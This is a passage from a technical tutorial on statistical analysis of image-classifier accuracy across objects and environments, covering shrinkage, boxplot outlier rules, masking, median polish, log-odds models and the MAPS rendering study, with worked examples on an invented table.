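Testers who use found photographs often can't get more images for a small cell, such as OOD-CV-v2's 12 sofas in unusual weather. They can leave small cells out, and Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox lets the user set a minimum size. But Herlihy, Truong and colleagues warn in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) that leaving out small groups can hide harm to the people in them. The paper's test data cover 5,000 diabetes patients, only six of whom are Hispanic women over 80.

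Another option is to generate more test data for small groups. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues, 2023) does this with a generative model trained on the test set. The generated data adds no new information, but the generator can apply patterns from the whole dataset to a group with few examples. It can also introduce errors, and the method is mainly for tabular data rather than images.

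*Shrinkage* keeps the original images and moves each measured accuracy towards an average:

estimate = w × cell's accuracy + (1 − w) × average, with w = T/(T + S).

Here T is the variance of the true accuracies around the average, and S is the cell's sampling variance, p(1 − p)/n. Sampling error contributes w²S to the expected squared error of the estimate, and the cell's true distance from the average contributes (1 − w)²T. The sum is smallest when w is T/(T + S). A cell with many images has a small S, so its estimate stays close to its measured accuracy, while the estimate for a cell with few images moves further toward the average.

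Suppose the true accuracies in Mountain have a spread of 10 points, so that T is 100. Orange scored 22% there, and Mountain's average is 60%. With 100 images, S is 17 and w is 0.85, so the estimate moves from 22% to about 28%. If the 22% came from 10 images, S would be 172 and w would be 0.37, and the estimate would be about 46%. (Ten images can't give exactly 22%, but 20% leads to much the same result.)

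The result depends heavily on T. Subtracting the noise from the variance of all seven objects in Mountain gives a true spread of 29 points. With that value, Orange's 22% from 100 images would move only to 23%. Without Orange and Mug, the spread is about 8 points, close to the assumed 10. To choose T, the tester therefore has to decide whether Orange belongs with the ordinary objects, which is largely what the analysis was supposed to determine.

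Shrinkage improves accuracy estimates on average, but not in every case. Fogliato and colleagues tested a version that moves each group's estimate towards a regression model's prediction. Compared with using the groups' raw accuracies, it cut the mean squared error by about 30% on multiple-choice benchmarks for language models, but raised it by 60% on the exact-match tasks of BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. Herlihy and colleagues use a related method, structured regression, which also draws on what the groups have in common.

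Shrinkage can improve estimates on average across all cells and still make the estimate for one unusual cell worse. Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*, simulated a clinical trial in which a drug worked for patients overall but not in one subgroup. Standard 95% intervals captured the true effect in that subgroup 95% of the time. Intervals from shrinkage methods captured it between 73% and 93% of the time, depending on the method, because the estimates overstated the drug's benefit there.

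Shrinkage did help to find the subgroup, which had the worst estimate in 63–67% of the simulated trials, compared with 51% without shrinkage. It probably helped because the subgroups differed in size, and shrinkage adjusts the noisy results of small groups the most. It would barely change the order of the cells in a column where every cell has 100 images, so the same benefit is unlikely there.

Using a single T for the whole table is also risky when some objects depend on the environment much more than others, as Orange does compared with Ball. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (Yavuz and Kaplan, 2026) simulated the mathematics scores of small groups of pupils in American states. In the states that differed most from the rest, a standard model with one shared variance gave 95% intervals that contained the true averages only 50% of the time. A model that estimated separate variances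 reached 93%, but its estimates were off by 10.7 score points on average, compared with 7.5 for the standard model.

Shrinkage can therefore hide a rare but real failure. At 46%, Orange in Mountain would look like a slightly weak cell, and the tester might never open its images. It is safer to report the raw accuracy and its Wilson interval beside the shrunken estimate. If the images are rendered, the tester can also add more to a suspicious cell. Going from 10 to 100 images would take 3DB about 22 minutes.

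## Boxplots and the rule that marks outliers

A table like 3DB's, with 320 cells, is hard to read number by number. A *boxplot* summarizes each row or column as a box, two lines and sometimes a few separate points, so a tester can compare many rows or columns at once. The statistician John Tukey introduced it in 1977, along with a rule for marking values that lie far from the rest.

### From a column of accuracies to a box

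The box for Yard summarizes its seven accuracies, which in order are 20, 70, 74, 80, 86, 88 and 92. The median is the middle value, 80. The quartiles cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the values. One way to find them is to take the median of each half, counting the overall median in both halves. The lower half is 20, 70, 74 and 80, so the first quartile is 72. The upper half is 80, 86, 88 and 92, so the third quartile is 87. The box runs from 72 to 87, with a line at 80. Its height, 15 points, is the interquartile range (IQR).

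The *fences* lie 1.5 IQR beyond the quartiles:

lower fence = 72 − 1.5 × 15 = 49.5

upper fence = 87 + 1.5 × 15 = 109.5.

Most software does not draw the fences. It draws a line, called a whisker, from each end of the box to the most extreme value inside the fence on that side, here Drill's 70 and Ball's 92. Mug's 20 lies below the lower fence, so it appears as a separate point.

Tukey also used outer fences, 3 IQR from the quartiles. Yard's lower outer fence is at 27, and Mug lies beyond it too. In *Unifying Boxplots*, Gang, Lin and Tong point out that Tukey called values between the inner and outer fences "outside" and more distant ones "far out", but didn't call either group outliers. People started treating the fences as a definitive test later.

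*How SignificIs A Boxplot Outlier?* (Dawson, 2011) describes a simpler boxplot without fences, whose whiskers always reach the lowest and highest values. In that version, Yard would have a long whisker down to 20 and no marked point, so it helps to check which kind a program draws.

### One box per environment, or one per object

A tester can draw a box for each column of the table or for each row. Each column's box shows how accuracy in one environment varies between objects.

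| Environment | Median | Box | Lower fence | Upper fence | Marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yard | 80 | 72 to 87 | 49.5 | 109.5 | Mug (20) |
| Field | 78 | 69 to 83 | 48 | 104 | Mug (18) |
| Hall | 64 | 60 to 71 | 43.5 | 87.5 | Mug (8) |
| Mountain | 70 | 44 to 78 | −7 | 129 | None |
| Pier | 30 | 29 to 37 | 17 | 49 | Mug (4), Ball (79) |

Pier's box is low, so the classifier does badly on most objects there. Mountain's box is tall because accuracy there differs a lot from object to object. A lone point below a box is an object on which the classifier does much worse than on the others in the same environment. Mug is such a point in four of the five environments, so the likely cause is the mug itself.

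The boxes for the rows show how accuracy on one object varies between environments.

| Object | Median | Box | Lower fence | Marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 90 | 86 to 90 | 80 | Pier (79) |
| Orange | 70 | 30 to 84 | −51 | None |
| Lemon | 80 | 60 to 82 | 27 | None |
| Shoe | 76 | 72 to 78 | 63 | Pier (40) |
| Drill | 66 | 60 to 66 | 51 | Pier (30) |
| Teapot | 70 | 64 to 72 | 52 | Pier (34) |
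| Mug | 16 | 8 to 18 | −7 | None |

A low box, like Mug's, means that the classifier rarely recognises that object anywhere. A tall box, like Orange's, means that accuracy depends heavily on the surroundings. A lone low point is an environment that is unusually bad for that object. Pier is such a point for four objects, so it is probably bad in general.

A short box is weaker evidence that the surroundings don't matter. Mug's box is 10 points tall, less than half the height of Lemon's, but the classifier is five times as accurate on mugs in Yard as in Pier. Mug's accuracy is so low to begin with that it can't fall by many points.

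Leclerc and colleagues published boxplots of ResNet-18's accuracy by environment and by object, using the same 1.5 IQR rule. Each environment's box summarised accuracy on 16 objects, and each object's box summarised accuracy in 20 environments. The objects' boxes showed that the background strongly affected accuracy on the orange and the lemon, and the environments' boxes showed the gap between "gray pier" and "factory yard".

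Leclerc and colleagues compared those two backdrops by their averages, but the line in a box marks the median. In the invented table, Pier's average is 35 and its median is 30, because Ball raises the average. A low average can come from a moderate drop for every object or a large drop for a few, and the box helps distinguish the two cases.

The same kind of summary works for other factors, such as orientation. Leclerc and colleagues found that accuracy varied less across orientations for symmetrical objects such as the tennis ball and the baseball, but could vary widely for the drill. Sampling error also contributes to the heights of such boxes.

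### Why 1.5, and how often the rule marks ordinary data

Tukey is usually said to have chosen 1.5 because 1 was too small and 2 too large. Tong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ChauBoxplot and AdaptiveBoxplot*, write that the rule lacks a rigorous theoretical foundation. Still, we can calculate how often it marks points as outliers when the data come from a normal distribution, the bell curve.

The quartiles of a normal distribution lie 0.6745 standard deviations from its mean, as McMaster University's *How to Interpret a Box Plot in Terms of a Normal Distribution* explains, so the IQR is about 1.35 standard deviations. The fences are therefore

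0.6745 + 1.5 × 1.349 ≈ 2.7

standard deviations from the mean, and about 0.7% of values lie beyond them. With a factor of 1, the share would be 4.3%. With a factor of 2, it would be 0.07%, or about one value in 1,350.

Each value in a very large, normally distributed sample has about a 0.7% chance of being marked, so a sample of 1,000 should have about seven marked points even if nothing is wrong. Leclerc and colleagues tested their coffee mug in 408 environments, and a boxplot of that many normally distributed accuracies would have about three marked points.

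The rule marks a much higher share of values in small samples. If the share stayed at 0.7%, only about 3% of samples of five would contain a marked point. Dawson drew 10,000 samples of each of several sizes and counted how many contained at least one marked point.

| Values in the sample | Normal data, any marked point (%) | Uniform data, any marked point (%) | Normal data, a point beyond the outer fences (%) |
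|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34 | 26 | 13 |
| 9 | 31 | 15 | 7 |
| 13 | 30 | 9 | 4 |
| 17 | 31 | 5 | 3 |
| 21 | 32 | 3 | 2 |

The column for uniform data, in which all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, helps to explain why. Its true quartiles are 0.25 and 0.75, so the true fences are −0.5 and 1.5. No value can lie beyond them, so every mark in that column comes from badly estimated quartiles. With five values, the middle ones sometimes fall close together by chance, which makes the box too short and puts the fences too close together. This problem fades for uniform data as the sample grows, but for normal data the share of samples with a mark never drops much below 30%, because a larger sample also has more chances to include an extreme value. The share reached 56% in a further simulation with 105 values per sample.

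A table of 21 objects in 20 environments would thus have about six environments with an object marked as an outlier, even if the accuracies in every environment were normally distributed. Dawson concludes that a point beyond the inner fences is never, on its own, significant evidence that something is wrong with the data. A point beyond the outer fences is stronger evidence, except in samples of fewer than ten, because over 5% of normal samples that small have such a point.

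Statisticians have proposed fences that depend on the number of values, n. Lin, Zhang and Tong (2025), in *When Tukey meets Chauvenet*, replace 1.5 with

k = Φ⁻¹(1 − 0.25/n)/1.35 − 0.5,

where Φ⁻¹(q) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share q of normal values lies. The aim is to mark half a point per sample, on average, when the data are normal. This prevents the flood of marks in large samples, but k only reaches 1.5 at about 72 values. For seven objects it is 0.84, so the fences are closer than Tukey's and the rule marks more points. In Hall it would add Ball, whose 86% lies above the new upper fence of 80.

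A stricter rule chooses the factor so that at most 5% of samples from a normal distribution contain any marked point. Lin and colleagues quote a 2005 formula by Sim and colleagues that gives a factor of 3.4 for nine values, 2.5 for 21 and 2.3 for 101. The formula doesn't cover samples as small as seven, but with a factor of 3.4, Yard's lower fence would drop to 21 and Mug would be only just below it.

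The best factor depends on how the marks will be used. In *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993) separate labelling, which picks out values for a closer look, from identification, which formally tests whether a value belongs with the others. They want a strict rule before anyone discards data, but accept a loose one for exploration. A factor of 1.5 is good enough for a tester deciding which images to open, because a false mark wastes only a few minutes. Reporting every marked cell as a weakness of the classifier would need a stricter rule.

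### Unusual is not the same as bad

A cell can be marked as an outlier even when the classifier does relatively well on it. Accuracy for Ball in Pier is 79%, which is marked in Pier's box because it is unusually high for that environment, and in Ball's box because it is unusually low for that object. Of the 35 cells, 24 have lower accuracy.

The outlier mark in Ball's box also depends on a single image. The fence is at 80, so one more correct answer would have put the cell exactly on it. The Math Doctors' *Boxes, Whiskers, and Outliers* describes a teacher whose worksheet treated a value on the fence as an outlier while a TI-83 calculator did not. The article answers that the fence's position is somewhat arbitrary, and a value doesn't suddenly become suspect on reaching it.

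Lemon has the opposite problem. Its accuracy in Pier is 28%, which is 58 points lower than in Yard, but it isn't marked as an outlier because it is just above the fence at 27%. The fence is that low because Lemon's 60% in Hall is the first quartile, which makes the box 22 points tall. If Lemon had scored 75% in Hall, the box would run from 75% to 82%, the fence would be at 64.5%, and the Pier result would be marked.

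A tester who relies only on the marks would open the images of Ball in Pier and skip those of Lemon in Pier, where the classifier does far worse. The tester can avoid this by also listing the cells with the lowest accuracy. Iglewicz and Hoaglin call outliers the tip of the iceberg, because finding the cause of one often reveals other, unmarked values that it affected. After noticing Pier because of Shoe, Drill and Teapot, the tester should look at every object there, marked or not.

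### How low values hide one another

In Mountain, the rule marks neither Mug's 16% nor Orange's 22%, although every other object scores at least 66% there. The first quartile of seven values lies halfway between the second and third lowest, here 22 and 66, which is 44. The third quartile is 78, so the IQR is 34 and the lower fence is

44 − 1.5 × 34 = −7.

No accuracy can be that low. Statisticians call this *masking*, where the outliers stretch the box and move the fence beyond themselves. One very low value among seven has little effect on the quartile, as with Mug in Yard, but two are enough to pull it down. In larger tables, it takes more. With 16 objects, as in 3DB's study, the first quartile lies between the fourth and fifth lowest accuracies, so it takes four very low ones to pull it down.

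Without Mug, the remaining six values in the column have quartiles of 66 and 80, the fence rises to 45, and Orange is marked. Leaving Mug out is reasonable if it has already failed the check on a plain white background. Dropping objects one by one until something gets marked is a bad idea, since this can produce a marked point in almost any column.

Changing the fence formula doesn't help much here. Lin and colleagues' smaller factor of 0.84 puts Mountain's fence at 15.6%, just below Mug. *Resistant outlier and the non-Gaussian case* (2001) measures distance from the median instead of the quartiles, so the share of points marked depends less on the sample size. For normal data, Tukey's fences are two IQRs from the median. Two IQRs below Mountain's median of 70% is 2%, which is still below both objects. All these rules measure distance in IQRs, and the two low values have already inflated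 Mountain's IQR.

### When the verdict depends on the software

Quartiles can be calculated in more than one way. For the numbers 1 to 5, The Math Doctors show that the first quartile is 2 if the lower half includes the median and 1.5 if it doesn't. In *Some Implementations of the Boxplot* (1989), Frigge, Hoaglin and Iglewicz surveyed popular statistics packages and found several definitions in use, for fences as well as quartiles. The choice of definition still matters in a small table.

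Drill's accuracies, in order, are 30, 60, 66, 66 and 70. Counting the median in both halves gives quartiles of 60 and 66 and a fence at 51, so Drill's 30% in Pier is marked. Leaving the median out of both halves gives quartiles of 45 and 68, and the fence is at

45 − 1.5 × 23 = 10.5.

The same 30% is now an ordinary value. Shoe, Teapot and Ball lose their marks in the same way.

With five environments, leaving out the median means that the rule can never mark a value. The first quartile is then halfway between the two lowest values, so the lowest value is half the gap between them below it. The third quartile is at least as high as the second-lowest value, so the IQR is also at least half that gap. The lowest value can therefore never be more than one IQR below the first quartile, and the rule requires more than 1.5. An object could score 100% in four environments and 0% in the fifth without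 producing a mark. This is an example of Iglewicz and Hoaglin's general warning that some popular rules can't detect even gross outliers in some situations.

Each column of the invented table has seven values, and its marked points are the same under both conventions. A tester with only a few rows or columns should state which convention the software uses, or leave out the marks.

Coarse accuracies cause a different problem, because they can make the IQR zero. With 10 images per cell, a column might contain the accuracies 80, 90, 90, 90, 90, 90 and 100. Both quartiles are 90, so the IQR is zero and the rule marks the 80 and the 100, although each is only one image away from 90. Gang and colleagues recommend replacing the IQR in such cases with a measure based on the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the values from their own median. In this column that deviation is also zero,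 because five of the seven values are identical. Using more images per cell would be a better fix.

### Accuracies near 0 or 100

Accuracy can't go below 0% or above 100%, and a fence beyond these limits is useless. Yard's upper fence of 109.5 means that no object could ever be marked for doing well there. At the lower end, the fence is above zero only if

Q1 − 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1) > 0, or Q1 > 0.6 × Q3,

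where Q1 and Q3 are the quartiles. Whenever the first quartile is 60% of the third or less, a total failure will go unmarked. This is the case for Mountain, Orange and Mug, so the rule has nothing to offer on some of the weakest parts of the table.

The limits also tend to make the data lopsided, or *skewed*. In an easy environment, most objects may score above 90% while a few trail far behind, because there is much more room below than above. Hubert and Vandervieren (2008) warn in *An adjusted boxplot for skewed distributions* that many points usually lie beyond the whiskers when data are skewed. If the objects' error rates follow an exponential distribution, with many small values and a long tail of larger ones, the quartiles are ln(4/3) and ln 4 times the average error rate, and the IQR is ln 3 times the average. The share of objects beyond the fence is then 1/(4 × 3^1.5), or 4.8%, about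 seven times the rate for normal data.

Hubert and Vandervieren adjust the fences with the *medcouple*, a measure of skewness that runs from −1 to 1. To calculate it, one pairs each value at or below the median with each value at or above it, and compares how far the two are from the median. The medcouple is the median of these comparisons, and it is negative when the longer tail is on the low side. The manual page for the method in the statistics program R, *adjboxStats function*, lists default multipliers of −4 and 3. With these, the lower fence for data with a negative medcouple M is

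Q1 − 1.5 × e^(−3M) × IQR,

and the upper fence moves closer to the box. In Yard, M is about −0.06 and the lower fence drops only from 49.5 to about 45, so Mug is still marked.

In Mountain, the adjustment makes matters worse. Mug and Orange give the column a medcouple of about −0.44, which lowers the fence from −7 to about −144. With only seven values, the method can't distinguish two separate failures from a naturally long tail, and it treats Mug and Orange as a tail. Adjusted fences work better on a long row, such as the 408 environments of 3DB's coffee mug, where the shape of the distribution is much clearer. Hofmann, Kafadar and Wickham (2011), in *Letter-value plots*, caution that with fewer than 200 values, detailed estimates beyond the quartiles may be unreliable.

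### What the box leaves out

Hubert and Vandervieren describe the boxplot as a tool for unimodal data, which has a single peak. Data with two peaks can give a misleading box. For example, an object tested in 20 environments might have an accuracy of 25% in nine, 75% in nine, 0% in one and 100% in one. Its box would run from 25 to 75, with the median at 50 and whiskers to 0 and 100. An object whose 20 accuracies were evenly spread from 0% to 100% would have almost the same boxplot. But the first object probably has a specific problem with nine environments that have something in common, while the second object's accuracies give no such clue. The median is also misleading for the first object, because its accuracy is never near 50%.

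Mountain's box has a milder form of this problem. Its lower edge is at 44, though no object scores between 22 and 66.

The simplest remedy is to plot every accuracy as a dot, either on top of the box or instead of it. Seven or 20 dots fit easily. For an object tested in five environments, a box shows no fewer numbers than the dots would. If the median counts in both halves, the quartiles, the median and the lowest and highest values are the five accuracies themselves. Dots can also be labelled with the environments' names, which the box leaves out. In Mountain, labelled dots would show Mug and Orange at the bottom with a wide gap above them, wherever the fences are set.

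Each of the seven objects does worse in Hall than in Field, but dots alone don't show this because they don't show which values belong to the same object. Field's box runs from 69 to 83 and Hall's from 60 to 71, so the boxes overlap slightly and the whiskers overlap a lot. From this overlap, a tester might conclude that the difference between the two places is small compared with the differences between objects, and perhaps due to chance.

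| Object | Field | Hall | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 90 | 86 | 4 |
| Orange | 84 | 70 | 14 |
| Lemon | 82 | 60 | 22 |
| Shoe | 78 | 72 | 6 |
| Drill | 66 | 60 | 6 |
| Teapot | 72 | 64 | 8 |
| Mug | 18 | 8 | 10 |

The average drop is 10 points. If the two places were equally hard for every object, all seven objects would change in the same direction by chance only about once in 64 tables. The boxes hide this because their height mostly reflects differences between easy and hard objects. Those differences are much the same in both places, so they cancel out when each object's accuracy in one place is subtracted from its accuracy in the other. Iglewicz and Hoaglin describe a similar case from quality control, in which supposedly random daily samples consist of morning and afternoon measurements that should be analysed in pairs.

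A boxplot of the drops has a box from 6 to 12 points and a median of 8. The lowest drop is 4, so the whole plot lies above zero. The upper fence is at 21, so the rule marks Lemon, whose drop is 22. Lemon in Hall was not marked in either of the original views. The mark is borderline, and the drop has a standard error of about six points, but the mark is still a reason for the tester to look at those images.

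A plot with one line per object, joining its accuracies in each environment, does this for the whole table at once. The environments have no natural order, so it helps to sort them by average accuracy. A drop in all the lines at the same environment, as at Pier, suggests that the environment is bad for the classifier. A line far below the others belongs to an object that the classifier seldom recognises. With many objects the lines become tangled, and a small panel for each object is clearer, with the other objects' lines in grey behind it.

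Such a plot also shows the failure that masking hid. Between Yard and Mountain, six of the seven lines drop by only two to six points, while Orange's drops by 66. Mug is still lowest in Mountain, but its line runs parallel to most of the others, so its low accuracy is not specific to that environment. A tester can measure how far Orange departs from the pattern with residuals, which are what remains of a cell's accuracy after subtracting the usual effects of its object and environment.

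## Separating the object, the environment and their combination

To find the residual for Orange in Mountain, a tester first has to predict the score from the usual effects of the object and the environment. The *additive model* does this with the averages in the table's margins:

predicted accuracy = object's average + environment's average − overall average.

Adding the object and environment averages counts the overall average twice, so it is subtracted once. For Orange in Mountain, the prediction is 58.8 + 60.0 − 59.6, or 59.2%. The classifier scored 22%, so the residual is −37.2 points.

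An object's or environment's *main effect* is its average minus the overall average. Mug's main effect is −46 points and Pier's is −25, but Orange's and Mountain's are both smaller than one point, so neither average would lead a tester to expect 22% for the pair. The table's residuals, rounded to whole points, are as follows.

| Object | Yard | Field | Hall | Mountain | Pier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
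| Ball | −9 | −8 | −2 | +2 | +16 |
| Orange | +16 | +15 | +11 | −37 | −4 |
| Lemon | +6 | +4 | −8 | +12 | −15 |
| Shoe | −2 | −2 | +2 | +6 | −5 |
| Drill | −2 | −3 | +1 | +7 | −4 |
| Teapot | −2 | −1 | +1 | +7 | −4 |
| Mug | −6 | −6 | −6 | +2 | +15 |

Squared distances show how much of the table's variation each part accounts for. The squared distances of the 35 accuracies from the overall average add up to 25,111. The objects' main effects account for 15,440 (61%), the environments' main effects for 6,226 (25%) and the residuals for 3,445 (14%). Orange in Mountain alone accounts for 40% of the residual part. The three parts add up exactly to the total because the table is complete and every cell counts equally. If cells are missing, the object and environment effects overlap, and the shares depend on which the tester subtracts first.

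Some of the remainder comes from sampling error. The average sampling variance of a cell is 16.9 squared points, and a table of seven rows and five columns has (7 − 1) × (5 − 1) = 24 residuals that can vary freely. Sampling error should therefore contribute about 24 × 16.9 = 406, or 12% of the remainder. With 10 images per cell, it would contribute about 4,060, which is more than the whole remainder found with 100 images per cell. The remainder would then be large even if the object and environment never interacted.

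### When one bad cell distorts the others

The failure on oranges in Mountain pulls down Orange's average, so the additive model underestimates its accuracy in every other environment. Orange's residuals of +11 to +16 in Yard, Field and Hall reflect this underestimate, not unusually good performance on oranges there. The failure also pulls down Mountain's average, which is why all six other objects have positive residuals in that column.

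When a single cell in a table of this size departs from the additive model, only 24/35 of the departure, or 69%, stays in that cell's residual. The rest spreads along the row and column. Fitted to the other 34 cells, the model predicts 76% for Orange in Mountain, so the real shortfall is 54 points instead of 37.

*Median polish*, also from Tukey, limits this distortion by using medians. The tester subtracts each row's median from the row, then each column's median from what is left, and repeats until all the medians are zero, which takes two rounds in the example. Orange in Mountain then has a residual of −54, and the other six objects in Mountain have residuals of zero. Shoe, Drill and Teapot are within two points of the prediction in every environment.

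Median polish removes Mug's generally low accuracy first, so Mug can no longer mask Orange as it did in Mountain's boxplot. But with five environments, three bad cells in one row are enough to shift its median and make the two good cells look like the exceptions. Median polish also doesn't divide the variation into shares that add up to the total, so a tester can use it to find unusual cells and use the ordinary averages for the shares.

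After median polish, the next largest residuals are +25 for Ball in Pier and +24 for Mug in Pier. Lemon has −16 in Pier and −14 in Hall. The +24 for Mug is suspicious because the classifier got only 4% of those images right.

### Points and odds

Median polish predicts −20% for Mug in Pier, because Mug's usual accuracy is 16% and Pier usually lowers accuracy by 36 points. Accuracy can't go below zero, so a measured 4% looks like a success. This *floor effect* can make an object that the classifier hardly ever recognises seem resistant to bad environments.

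One way around this is to compare odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. An accuracy of 80% gives odds of 4, and 20% gives odds of 0.25.

| Object | Yard (%) | Pier (%) | Drop in points | Odds in Yard | Odds in Pier | Odds fall by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 92 | 79 | 13 | 11.5 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Orange | 88 | 30 | 58 | 7.3 | 0.43 | 17.1 |
| Lemon | 86 | 28 | 58 | 6.1 | 0.39 | 15.8 |
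| Shoe | 80 | 40 | 40 | 4.0 | 0.67 | 6.0 |
| Drill | 70 | 30 | 40 | 2.3 | 0.43 | 5.4 |
| Teapot | 74 | 34 | 40 | 2.8 | 0.52 | 5.5 |
| Mug | 20 | 4 | 16 | 0.25 | 0.042 | 6.0 |

Shoe loses 40 percentage points of accuracy between Yard and Pier and Mug loses only 16, but the odds of a right answer fall sixfold for both. The object and the environment therefore interact when the change is measured in points. When it is measured in odds, Mug behaves much like Shoe, Drill and Teapot, though Ball still does better than these four and the two fruits still do worse.

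*Logistic regression* is the usual way to fit an additive model in odds. It uses the logarithm of the odds, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition:

log(p / (1 − p)) = constant + object's effect + environment's effect.

A program chooses the effects that make the observed numbers of right and wrong answers most probable. The predicted accuracies always lie between 0% and 100%. For the invented table, the model predicts 3.6% for Mug in Pier, close to the measured 4%. It predicts 59% for Orange in Mountain, so the failure on that combination is as striking as before.

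Changing the accuracy scale can remove some interactions, but not those where two objects switch order between environments. Orange is 18 points ahead of Drill in Yard and 44 points behind it in Mountain, and any rescaling that keeps higher accuracies above lower ones preserves this reversal. When the order stays the same and only the sizes of the drops differ, as with Shoe and Mug, the interaction may depend on the scale, so a tester should say which scale the claim refers to.

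The choice of scale can change the direction of an interaction. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) tests vision-language models on blind people's photographs of products, many of which are blurred or rotated. It uses logistic regression with interaction terms and reports the results as changes in odds. The last two columns below give predictions, calculated from the published counts, for photographs that are both blurred and rotated. The first adds the losses in points, and the second multiplies the changes in odds.

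| Model | Clear photo (%) | Blurred (%) | Rotated (%) | Both (%) | Both, from points (%) | Both, from odds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.5 | 78.3 | 89.1 | 57.3 | 68.9 | 31.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.7 | 79.0 | 87.3 | 66.7 | 70.5 | 53.4 |
| Llama | 86.1 | 49.7 | 70.9 | 36.0 | 34.4 | 27.9 |
| Molmo | 86.8 | 51.7 | 34.5 | 18.7 | −0.5 | 7.9 |

GPT-4.1 does worse on photographs that are both blurred and rotated than predicted from the points, which suggests that the two faults make each other worse, but much better than predicted from the odds, which suggests the opposite. Gemini's results conflict in the same way, and for Molmo the prediction from the points is impossible. These differences are uncertain, because only 55 photographs were rotated without any other fault and each group contains different products. For GPT-4.1, both differences are smaller than two standard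 errors.

Percentage points are better for measuring the practical consequences of a weakness, because they correspond to the number of extra errors a user has to deal with. Moving from Yard to Pier adds 400 wrong labels per 1,000 images for shoes and 160 for mugs. Odds are better for comparing how much an environment disrupts the classifier for two objects that start from very different accuracies.

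This happens because a classifier gives every class a score and picks the highest, so a right answer becomes wrong only when another class scores higher than the right one. If Pier reduces the right class's lead by the same amount in every image, many shoe images become errors because their lead is small. Most mug images are already errors, so few correct answers remain that could change. If the leads also follow a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, the odds of a correct answer fall by the same factor for both objects.

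*From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) uses a similar additive form for vision-language models that list the objects in a picture. On the log-odds scale, it adds an object's difficulty for all models, a term for the particular model, and the effect of showing a different view of the image.

Odds have drawbacks too. They are very uncertain when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. The sixfold fall in Mug's odds rests on four right answers in Pier, and its 95% interval runs from about twofold to eighteenfold. With no right answers, the odds are zero and have no logarithm. Odds also don't correct for guessing. On a question with four options, a model that recognises nothing still gets about 25% right.

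### A failure that depends on the zoom

Some failures depend on a third factor, which a table of objects by environments averages over. For example, ResNet-18 fails on the orange at twofold zoom in a mountain scene. Leclerc and colleagues found this failure by recording the network's accuracy for each pairing of background and zoom, averaged over random poses.

A tester could easily miss this in the larger table. If a cell contains equal numbers of images at five zoom levels, and the classifier scores 85% at four of them and 0% at the fifth, the cell's accuracy is 68%, which looks like a slight weakness. Separating the zoom levels would reveal the problem but would also turn 3DB's 320 cells into 1,600, with a fifth as many images in each. Leclerc and colleagues studied this interaction for a single orange, so their result doesn't show whether other objects also fail at twofold zoom in that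 scene.

Interactions may come from the training data. In *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) trained networks on some pairings of object class and viewpoint and tested them on others. Every class and every viewpoint appeared in training. Accuracy on the missing pairings rose substantially when the training images covered more of the other pairings, even with the same total number of images. A classifier may therefore do badly on a new combination of familiar parts, but 3DB's orange experiment doesn't test whether this explains the failure.

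### MAPS: nine factors and 20 classifiers

Testing every combination of nine factors with five values each would take almost two million scenes per object. *MAPS* (Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues, 2026) instead samples the possible scenes and uses regression to estimate each factor's effect.

Their collection has 2,618 realistic 3D models from 560 ImageNet classes, with a median of four per class. All come from Sketchfab, an online library. The program that renders them can vary nine factors:

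- the camera's distance, its roll, its elevation, and its azimuth (its direction around the object);
- the light's power, elevation and azimuth;
- the hue and saturation of the background, which is a plain colour.

Galella and colleagues first checked that classifiers could recognise each 3D model in at least one scene. For each model, a search program rendered six scenes with different settings and ranked them by the probability that a classifier gave to the right class. It then adjusted the settings towards those of the higher-ranked scenes and repeated the process. The search stopped at the first correct label or after 100 rounds, and could restart up to ten times. AlexNet, a network from 2012, recognised 98.6% of the 3D models. ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a transformer, each recognised 99.5%.

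All three networks failed on five 3D models. These were mostly long objects, such as a bullet train, and looked tiny even with the camera at the closest permitted distance. ViT-B/16 recognised all five when the camera could move closer.

This check can rule out a broken or mislabelled 3D model, but it is easy to pass. The search for ViT-B/16 took a median of seven rounds, or 42 images. A classifier that labels an object correctly only 13.4% of the time, as with 3DB's mug on a white background, would have a 99.8% chance of labelling it correctly at least once in 42 random images. A directed search makes this even more likely. In the main experiment, none of the 20 classifiers recognised the scarf in any random scene, although its 3D model had passed the check. A tester should therefore also report the accuracy in a fixed, easy setting.

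For the main experiment, Galella and colleagues grouped all 560 classes by meaning into 20 clusters, then took the most central class of each cluster and its four nearest neighbours, giving 100 classes. They rendered 5,000 scenes for every 3D model in these classes, using *Latin hypercube sampling*. This method divides each factor's range into as many equal slices as there are scenes and uses every slice once, so the scenes cover the ranges more evenly than purely random draws would.

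The regression predicts the *margin*, which is the score of the right class minus the highest score of any other class. The margin is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. It can keep falling after accuracy has reached 0%, so it can still show that a bad scene has become worse. The team fitted two regressions for each pair of classifier and 3D model. One had only linear terms, and the other added squared terms and interactions between pairs of factors.

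Camera distance had the largest straight-line effect on average, and the margin shrank as the camera moved away. The camera's roll and elevation and the background's saturation also had considerable effects, while the light mattered less. In the second regression, elevation had a strong squared effect because classifiers did much worse on views from far above or far below than on views from the front. A straight-line fit mostly misses this pattern because the losses on the two sides cancel out. Distance and elevation were among the three strongest factors for all 20 classifiers.

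ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet (69.76% and 69.78%) and similar accuracy on the MAPS images, but the background's saturation and the light's power affected them quite differently. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, resembled the transformers more than it resembled older convolutional networks. All 20 classifiers were trained on ImageNet's standard training set, and the most accurate scores 84.1% on its validation images. The results therefore don't show whether current vision-language models have the same weaknesses.

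### How the ranking depends on the range

Galella and colleagues put the factors on a common scale by dividing each by its standard deviation, and did the same with the margin. A factor's coefficient in the straight-line regression is then

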